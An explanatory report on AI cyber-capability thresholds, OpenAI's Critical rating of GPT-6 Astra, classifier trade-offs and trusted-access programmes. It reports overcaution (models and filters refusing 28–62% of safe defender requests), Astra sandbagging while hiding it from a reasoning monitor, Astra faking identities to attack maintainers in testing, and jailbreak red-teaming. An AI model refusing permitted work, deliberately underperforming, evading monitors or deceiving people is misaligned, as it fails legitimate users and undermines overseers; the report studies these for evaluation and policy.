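The hardest part is deciding whether a model has the ability, because no single test measures something as broad as attacking well-protected systems, and staff have to judge from a collection of scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Test results can therefore show that a model has reached a threshold but can't rule it out.

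For this reason, a developer may add safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. An invented example shows why this can make sense. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million in delays and lost sales, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cost $190 million. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, then adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when

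190*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 5%

A developer with these costs should add safeguards even if it is 90% sure that the model is below the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a safety margin by setting "alert thresholds" designed to give a warning before a model reaches the critical level. A model that crosses one gets a closer assessment, which usually leads to safeguards. If the assessment finds that the model is still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may move the alert threshold instead.

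As models improve, it also gets harder to rule out that they have reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) said this in February about its threshold for AI that automates AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

### The current cyber thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of cyber capability. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* describes the lower level, High, as covering models that might produce working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy intrusions into companies. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

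A model reaches the upper level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

A *hardened* system is one that its makers or owners have set up to resist attack, for example by turning on extra protections and removing unneeded features. Both conditions are about what the model can do alone, not how much it would help a person or how much damage an attack would do.

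A model reaches Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", whether or not it works alone. Google DeepMind measures this uplift against a world without generative AI, so the threshold depends on total uplift, not marginal uplift. It considers marginal uplift later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable, by looking at what other public models can do and how good their safeguards are. This seems a sensible way to use both figures, though it avoids the "boiling frog" problem only in the threshold, not in the release decision.

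Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models' abilities into tiers and was published to comply with a California law. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's cyber abilities, although the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. The decision was cautious, but an outsider could not have predicted it from that policy or used the policy to check it.

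The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes how Meta's framework links levels to actions more strictly. Meta releases a model at the lowest of its three levels, withholds it at the middle level, and stops its development at the top level. The top level requires that the model "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, which is close to a test of marginal uplift.

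The same model could get different ratings under these policies. An agent that breaks into hardened targets without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level even if a free rival could do the same, but it would not meet a threshold that requires a model to uniquely enable an attack. A chatbot that helped criminals do enormous damage, but left them to carry out the attacks themselves, could reach Google DeepMind's threshold without being Critical for OpenAI. Ratings from different companies are therefore of little use for comparing models unless the definitions match.

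### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI then tightened the controls it had introduced after the Hugging Face incident, strengthened the protection of Astra's parameters and stopped any work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

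On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI had introduced the first safeguards more than three weeks before this firm rating. The rating did not prevent the release, because OpenAI's policy lets it release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI had retired its old capture-the-flag tests because they were saturated, so it relied on harder ones. *ExploitBench* uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it. It earns credit for each of 16 stages of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary commands. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

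Astra could have earned this score without succeeding in every attempt, because a model gets five attempts at each flaw and one complete success earns full credit. A model that succeeded in 70% of its attempts at every flaw would fail all five attempts at a given flaw only 0.2% of the time, and so would have about a 90% chance of a perfect score.

OpenAI also suspected *contamination*, meaning that the model's training data included a test's answers or something close to them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw from its training data and used it to get full control. This skill would be useful against someone running old software, but it isn't evidence that Astra can exploit a flaw that wasn't in its training data.

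OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored only 39% on this version. Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit and the two percentages may credit partial progress differently. OpenAI reports that Astra still gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it is very unlikely to have memorised.

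ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, is stricter in that an attempt counts only if the model exploits the intended flaw, so remembering a different one doesn't help. The test currently has 869 challenges. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI now keeps the test environment offline throughout.

Other tests compare Astra with its predecessor directly. OpenAI ran the first two in this table, and Irregular ran the others.

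| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four tries | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software of the kind that helps contain AI agents | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current commercial software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | Carry out a long attack with many stages | 59% | 27% |

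SRE-Bench uses privately written programs, so contamination is unlikely to explain that result. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days.

The evidence closest to the threshold's wording comes from tests that OpenAI's experts supervised. The experts could watch for safety problems and check the results, but they could not steer Astra towards promising parts of a program or away from dead ends, as human researchers usually do with an AI model. Astra had the target's source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the problem).

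One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer itself. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The other target was the core of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

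One attack requires the victim to open a file in the browser, and the other, an operating-system exploit, works only for someone who already has an account on the machine. More importantly, the first condition for Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only two and gives no success rate for either. OpenAI also doesn't specify which of the two conditions it thinks Astra met. The rating was reasonable as a precaution, but the published tests alone don't prove that Astra met the first condition. AISI's later Zero Energy result is evidence that it met the second, because Astra took over a whole network with no hints about how to do it.

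### Whether OpenAI and Irregular disagree

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk" to real systems. FrontierCyber is its most relevant test because the targets are real, current products without planted flaws. In the latest version of a widely used database system, for example, Astra found a zero-day that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Irregular estimates that each success cost roughly a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

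| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were only partly right. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, but there were only seven, and a model with an independent one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time. The result shows that Astra can't reliably solve challenges at that level, though it may still be able to compromise some targets that difficult.

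OpenAI reports a working attack on the official release of a hardened browser, which appears to conflict with Irregular's statement that it observed no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

In Irregular's browser test, Astra also got its own code running inside a common browser. But Irregular had turned off the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to get past it. Irregular does not count this as a complete break-in. In OpenAI's test, the sandbox was on and Astra escaped it. Even OpenAI's experts were at first wrong about which protections the target in that test had.

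The two companies also gave the model different resources. Astra spent 41 hours on OpenAI's browser test and could search the web. Irregular gave models no access to the public internet, so a model might have lacked useful documentation. The same model could easily fail against a target in one setting and succeed in the other.

Both companies withhold details to protect products that still have the flaws, so outsiders can't check whether any target was in both sets of tests. The most likely explanation is that the companies agree about most of the facts but use "hardened" for different levels of protection. If the term means current software with its normal protections on, Irregular's zero-days in databases and phones add to the case for a Critical rating. If it means the best-defended systems, Irregular's results don't support the rating, which then depends almost entirely on OpenAI's two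 expert-led tests. Even with an agreed definition, it would still be unclear how many other well-protected products Astra could break as it broke the browser. Running both companies' tests on the same targets, with the same time and tools, would do much to answer that question.

### Developers as judges of their own models

OpenAI wrote the word "hardened" into its threshold, chose the targets, ran most of the tests and decided that the result met the definition. Critics of safety policies object in general to companies assessing themselves this way. For example, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, credits Google DeepMind with some improvements but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

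Developers can also revise their thresholds at any time, which makes the thresholds weaker commitments than they appear. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, one of which changed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Revisions can be improvements, and Anthropic publishes a list of them.

Anthropic partly accepts the criticism. Its policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

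OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, delayed parts of the model's development and reached a stronger conclusion about hardened targets than Irregular did. It therefore did not underrate the model to release it sooner, which is the obvious concern when a company rates its own model. But the high rating does not prove that OpenAI was impartial, because a frightening rating can also be good publicity.

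OpenAI had more room for self-interest in its next judgement, that the safeguards were good enough for a public release. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. The full report behind the decision is internal because it contains information that could help attackers. Four private companies tried to get past the safeguards, and OpenAI gave them more insight into what was being blocked than an ordinary user has. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get help with exploits, which the company then addressed. These results are useful evidence, but the outside testers were applying OpenAI's policies and definition of success.

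Government testing before the release was less extensive than OpenAI's August announcement might have suggested. The company had promised to work with relevant government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. The system card's section on cyber capability contains one outside assessment, by Irregular, and no results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models.

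AISI tested Astra before release, but on a different question, whether people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning. In those tests, Astra followed instructions about what to put in its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran out of time to test Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model would evade monitoring in practice. AISI's Zero Energy results came after the public had access to Astra.

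A model that can control its written reasoning could fail a threshold test on purpose and hide that it did. When OpenAI told Astra to score badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and conceal that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably wouldn't be able to detect such behaviour reliably. Astra's Critical rating still stands because the model scored high, but any future claim that a model is below a threshold will be weaker. An outside tester who sees the same answers would have the same problem.

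Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent evaluators saw Astra create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software. OpenAI included these findings in the system card but not in its launch announcement.

But outside testing depends on the developer's cooperation. After Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, Anthropic paused all outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. It resumed them with new requirements for the evaluators. The pause was sensible, but while it lasted, only Anthropic could test the cyber abilities of those models.

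## Dual use and the argument for deciding by user

OpenAI rated a model Critical but released it because it judged that the safeguards would stop attackers while letting other people keep working. The safeguards therefore have to distinguish attackers from everyone else, and the request alone often doesn't contain enough information to do that.

A capability is *dual-use* if it serves both defence and attack. In cybersecurity, the same request can often serve either purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The code's maintainer would use the answer to fix the vulnerabilities, while an intruder with a copy of the code would use it to break in.

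Some requests are much more useful to an attacker than others. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) has 430 tasks built around known vulnerabilities, each with three requests: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. A *proof of concept* is a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, such as a file that crashes the program. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that these demonstrations can give attackers a blueprint but also show security teams what to protect.

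Three security experts graded each proof of concept from 1 to 4, giving higher grades to those that left an attacker less to do. The researchers then gave some of them to a DeepSeek model and asked for a full exploit. With a top-grade proof of concept, the model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one. At the next grade down, it succeeded on 17 of 24, compared with 14. The higher-graded proofs of concept therefore helped the model more, but pairs of experts chose the same grade only about half the time. In 18% of cases, they disagreed about whether a request belonged in the safer or the riskier half of the scale.

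Asking users to explain their purpose doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can lie. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that had a different introduction and asked for the same actions.

### How a classifier trades one error for another

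A classifier typically scores how dangerous a request looks and blocks anything above a cut-off. A lower cut-off stops more attackers but also blocks more honest users. Better classifiers make fewer mistakes at any given cut-off, but when a maintainer and an intruder send the same words, any cut-off will either block both or allow both.

Anthropic's classifiers allow benign requests and block harmful and ambiguous ones. Ambiguous requests clearly concern cybersecurity but could be defensive. Anthropic's example is finding vulnerabilities.

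The classifiers also block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls these requests the "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

Fable 5 can therefore block an honest user's request for two reasons. Blocking a programmer's ordinary debugging is a mistake or an effect of the safety margin, and a more accurate classifier would help. But if a maintainer asks for vulnerabilities in their own code and is blocked, the classifier is working as Anthropic intended, so only a different policy or some way of knowing who is asking would help.

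### Why most blocked requests can come from honest users

Suppose a model receives a million security-related requests, and attackers send one in every thousand. The figures in this example are invented. At a strict cut-off, the classifier catches 99% of attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones. At a lenient cut-off, it catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.1%.

| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
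|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked, of 1,000 | 990 | 900 |
| Honest requests blocked, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocked requests that are honest | 91% | 53% |

The general formula is

Honest share of blocked requests = *f*(1 − *a*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *a*) + *ca*)

where *a* is the share of requests that attackers send, *c* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of honest requests it blocks by mistake. When *a* is tiny, even a small *f* produces more blocked honest users than blocked attackers.

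The strict cut-off can still be the right choice. It stops 90 more attackers' requests than the lenient one but blocks 8,991 more honest requests, or about 100 for each extra attacker's request stopped. It is worth using if an attacker's request would, on average, do more than 100 times as much harm as blocking an honest one. That is easy to believe when the request is for help breaking into a hospital's computers, but not when it is for background information that anyone can look up. Anthropic made a similar judgement when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic.

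Now suppose the developer verifies who its users are, and attackers send only one in every 100,000 requests from verified users. With no classifier, a million requests from these users would include ten from attackers. The strict classifier also missed ten when it screened the general public, but it blocked 9,990 honest requests.

This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of verification. Attackers who can get through an identity check may be more capable than average, so their ten requests could do more harm. A developer would still have reason to monitor verified users.

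### What safeguards have cost defenders

Security researchers complained about Fable 5 soon after its release. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model rejected anything tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. SC Media reports both complaints and notes that Anthropic had called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal".

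At the end of June, Anthropic tightened the safeguards further with a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon researchers' report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, objects in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

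Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, after an Anthropic update at the start of September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Some of the disruption in June was therefore avoidable, and came from Anthropic's decision to start with cautious settings and loosen them later.

OpenAI warned users about similar problems before it released Astra. It expected its checks to sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. The checks could also interrupt long-running agents or work with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so it already decides partly by user.

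Saebo and colleagues measured the problem systematically in November 2026. They counted requests for lower-risk proofs of concept or explanations of flaws as safe, and requests for higher-risk proofs of concept or any exploit as risky. Five of the seven closed models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request. These five also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests, including every request for a lower-risk proof of concept.

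A model that explained every flaw but refused to write any proof of concept or exploit would have done slightly better than any of the five models, answering 73% of the safe requests and refusing all the risky ones. GPT-6 Astra came closest, answering 72% of the safe requests. The developers' filters, not the models' own judgement, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the filters seem to have sorted requests by type with little regard to how dangerous each one was. Claude Opus 4.8 even refused more of the lower-risk proofs of concept (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%).

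Saebo and colleagues also tried adding a plausible purpose to the requests, such as saying that the user worked on a security team. This made little difference to three of the five models tested, but Opus 5.5 became less willing to help with safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky ones. The benchmark treats every exploit as something a model should refuse to write, but penetration testers write exploits with their clients' permission, so it probably understates how much refusals hinder their work.

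Older models had a similar problem. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of those about system hardening and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed the mention, the 21.8% fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak. A developer that wants to use identity as evidence therefore has to check it outside the conversation.

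Hugging Face ran into this problem when commercial models refused to help analyse the July attack. Its staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting real attack commands. They used GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran itself, and finished in hours what would usually take days. The safeguards delayed the investigation but didn't stop it. A company that couldn't run its own model would have been worse off. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

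All these studies and cases record refusals, but none measures the damage that resulted. A defender whose request is refused can often rephrase it, use another model or do the work by hand. Refusals do slow defenders down a lot, but their effect on how many flaws stay unfixed could be much smaller than the refusal rates suggest.

### The argument in six premises

A safeguard that treats all users alike must either help some attackers or turn away many defenders. The argument for deciding by user offers a way out:

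1. The capability gives attackers meaningful uplift.
2. The content of a request does not reveal the user's intent.
3. A user's identity is useful evidence of intent.
4. Restricting access keeps enough attackers from the capability for long enough to matter.
5. Defenders use that time to find and repair flaws.
6. The harm this prevents exceeds the cost to the people excluded.

The conclusion is that developers should reserve the most dangerous capabilities for users they have reason to trust. The argument depends on all six premises. If requests revealed intent, for example, a classifier could block malicious ones without checking anyone's identity. Even if all six are true, they justify only a temporary restriction. Once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, the restriction hurts the defenders it excludes without hindering attackers.

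Linder and colleagues accept that content doesn't reveal intent, but they still think developers should judge requests mainly by content. They rate a request on five properties: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how harmful that attack could be, how much expertise the work takes, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. By their ratings, a scan of private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack, while a request to scan the code, write exploits and use them against other people's systems covers almost the whole attack.

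That seems right, and it narrows the second premise. Developers can tell little from a request's content about who is asking, but they can tell a lot about how bad a mistake would be, so they need to check identity only where a mistake would be serious. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that judging each request separately can miss an attack spread over many requests, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. They suggest combining their method with access tiers based on verification.

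A user's identity is evidence of their intent because people in some jobs have an obvious legitimate reason to ask and a lot to lose from misuse. A member of a hospital's security team who asks about flaws in the hospital's software is probably trying to fix them. The evidence is imperfect, since employees can turn against their employers and criminals can steal accounts.

### The case for restriction

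Supporters of restriction argue that refusing a defender does less harm than helping an attacker, because the defender loses time while the attacker could use a very capable model to shut down a hospital. They also argue that if both sides got such a model on the same day, attackers would probably benefit first, because they can act on a new capability faster than defenders can. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Organisations usually take much longer to install a fix.

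In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren writes that the White House's strategy after Mythos appeared was to give defenders a head start. American companies and agencies would use the best models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar ones. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind, which gives a rough idea of how long the head start might last.

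Supporters also see verification as a way to give defenders more access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It says the company can offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work, because it checks who the users are. OpenAI says it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wants objective criteria to determine who qualifies. On this view, the realistic alternative to trusted access is one heavily filtered model for everybody, which would leave defenders worse off.

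This last point is the strongest, because it answers the complaints about Fable 5 directly. It helps only the defenders who get in, however.

There is some evidence that defenders use such tools (premise 5). OpenAI reported in April 2026 that Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, had helped repair more than 3,000 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. That doesn't show that defenders needed a head start, since they might have made the same repairs even if attackers also had the tool.

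### The case for broad access

Advocates of broad access argue that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and that each additional defender can help many people. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software and its maintainers repair it, everyone who installs the fix is safer. A programme for selected organisations leaves out most of the people who might find such flaws. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe wants access for security teams of every size, open-source enthusiasts, students and academics, because nobody knows in advance who will work out how to turn a model into a reliable defensive tool.

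Saxe also disputes that the models give attackers much uplift (premise 1). Drawing on a long career in security, he says that hired testers nearly always break in, so attackers already had plenty of ways in before AI. He argues that if a lack of zero-days had been holding them back, break-ins should have visibly surged by now, and he sees no surge.

This is a serious argument, but the surge may be missing because the restrictions were working. When Saxe wrote, the strongest models were either restricted or behind heavy safeguards. Saxe could reply that the public already had GPT-5.5, which had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's Last Ones range. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards too. Attackers may also need more time to adopt new tools.

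In June 2026, Stamos led an open letter against the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current and former heads of security. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They objected on grounds of marginal uplift, naming publicly available models that could do similar work, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi. For the same reason, they doubted that a restriction would keep the capability from attackers (premise 4).

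The objection also applies to defenders. If other models are nearly as good as Fable, defenders don't lose much when they lose access to it. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, called the letter's statements contradictory. He also pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos's cyber capabilities in the first place.

The advocates' other main argument is historical. Saxe points to Metasploit, a public toolkit of working exploits, and to fuzzing, a method of finding flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. People feared that both would help attackers, but both became standard tools for defenders. Moussouris notes that in the 1990s the US classed strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. She adds a more recent case in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber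 Defense*. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, restricted "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also covered incident response and vulnerability reporting. Negotiators spent years securing exemptions for defenders.

These examples show that badly written restrictions can do lasting harm to defenders, and that fears about new security tools have been exaggerated before. They are weaker evidence that restricting today's models would fail. Encryption mostly protects people, whereas a model that writes exploits helps both attackers and defenders. Metasploit and fuzzing need a skilled user, while RAND's follow-up with Claude Code suggests that an agent's user needs little skill.

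Some critics accept part of the argument for restriction. Ferren thinks as many defenders as possible should have these capabilities, even if some attackers get them too, but calls controlled programmes such as Project Glasswing "a strong start". Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) calls for independent audits and more published data, but not necessarily for such models to be made widely available.

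Neither side relies on classifiers to separate attackers from defenders, and both want flaws fixed before attackers find them. They disagree most about whether attackers will soon have an equivalent model anyway (premise 4) and whether the restriction's benefits outweigh the harm to the people it leaves out (premise 6). That harm depends heavily on how many defenders a programme admits. Glasswing had about 200 members in June 2026, while OpenAI said in April that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The case for broad access is much stronger against a programme of Glasswing's size than against one that any competent defender can join within a day.

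## Restricting access by verified identity

A trusted access programme lets a developer keep strict safeguards on a model for the public and relax them for people it has checked. The process in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has five steps:

1. A person or organisation applies from the account that will use the model.
2. The applicant proves who they are. An individual shows a physical photo ID issued by a government and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
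3. The applicant describes their security work and how they will use the model.
4. The developer grants a tier of access, which determines how much the safeguards let through.
5. The developer monitors use and can narrow or withdraw access.

Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days. That is fast enough for most planned work, but a company that discovers intruders in its network would need to have applied already to get access immediately.

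### Identity and trustworthiness

A passport check can confirm an applicant's identity, but it can't show what she will do with the model. Verifying identity is still useful because a banned user can't simply open a new account under another name, the police can find a user who commits a crime, and the developer can check an applicant's claims about her job.

Developers need other evidence to judge whether applicants are trustworthy. For its middle tier, Anthropic may ask a small testing firm for a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A firm like that has a lot to lose from misuse, but its testers' certificates show skill rather than honesty. Anthropic also takes organisations' word that they meet some conditions, such as running background checks on staff.

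Attackers can also take over a trustworthy user's account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes verifying a person's identity once from protecting the account at every later login. A hardware key, a small physical device that holds the login credential, protects those logins by making the credential much harder to steal. But it can't stop the account's owner from misusing the model.

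When an organisation joins, the developer mostly checks the organisation and leaves it to choose the users. This makes the number of users important. If each user independently has a probability *q* of being malicious or losing control of their account, the chance of at least one such case among *n* users is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *q*, the chance that any one user is bad, is 0.1% (an invented figure). The chance of at least one bad user is then about 2.5% with 25 users, 7% with 75 and 39% with 500. Anthropic limits its highest tier to 25 users and its middle tier to 75, but sets no default limit for the lowest, where a bad user could do less harm.

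### Earlier proposals

Toby Shevlane proposed in *Structured access* (2022) that developers let people use an AI system through a controlled service instead of handing out copies, so that developers could allow safe uses and block dangerous ones. Every closed model now works roughly like this.

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. Trusted access applies the identity check to a model's users rather than its developers.

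*Asymmetry by Design* (Shaun Ee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest forerunner. It proposed "differential access" to give cyber defenders an advantage. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Defenders would have priority even under the strictest approach. Project Glasswing was close to this, while the programmes that now take applications from thousands of users use managed access.

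### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits, and said it would donate $4 million to open-source security organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reports that a draft Anthropic accidentally made public in March described the model as "currently far ahead" of all others in cyber capabilities. GPT-5.5's results on AISI's ranges soon showed that this lead was short-lived.

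In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries and many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose partners largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing this way is sensible when places are few, but Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such capabilities. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Glasswing had admitted about one in a thousand.

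Before the launch, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

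Repairs have been slower. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and many partners were using the model to write patches as well. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's October changes, gives the totals by then as 129,000 verified flaws from partners and 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning, and notes that these flaws have not necessarily been fixed.

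These results support only part of the claim that defenders will use a head start to repair flaws. Defenders used the model, but a head start protects people only to the extent that maintainers write fixes and users install them before attackers find the same flaws. The number of flaws found doesn't measure how often that happened.

### From Glasswing to three tiers

After the paired release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with version 5.1.

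Anthropic has also let defenders benefit from Mythos without giving them direct control of it. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that large business customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. In October, it began offering open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models. A maintainer who only wants a list of flaws and fixes doesn't need a model that will also write attacks.

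Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers on 6 October, replacing both Glasswing and an older programme that had a single level of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply.
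- Specialized Access is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

All three tiers include Mythos models but differ in what the safeguards allow. Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

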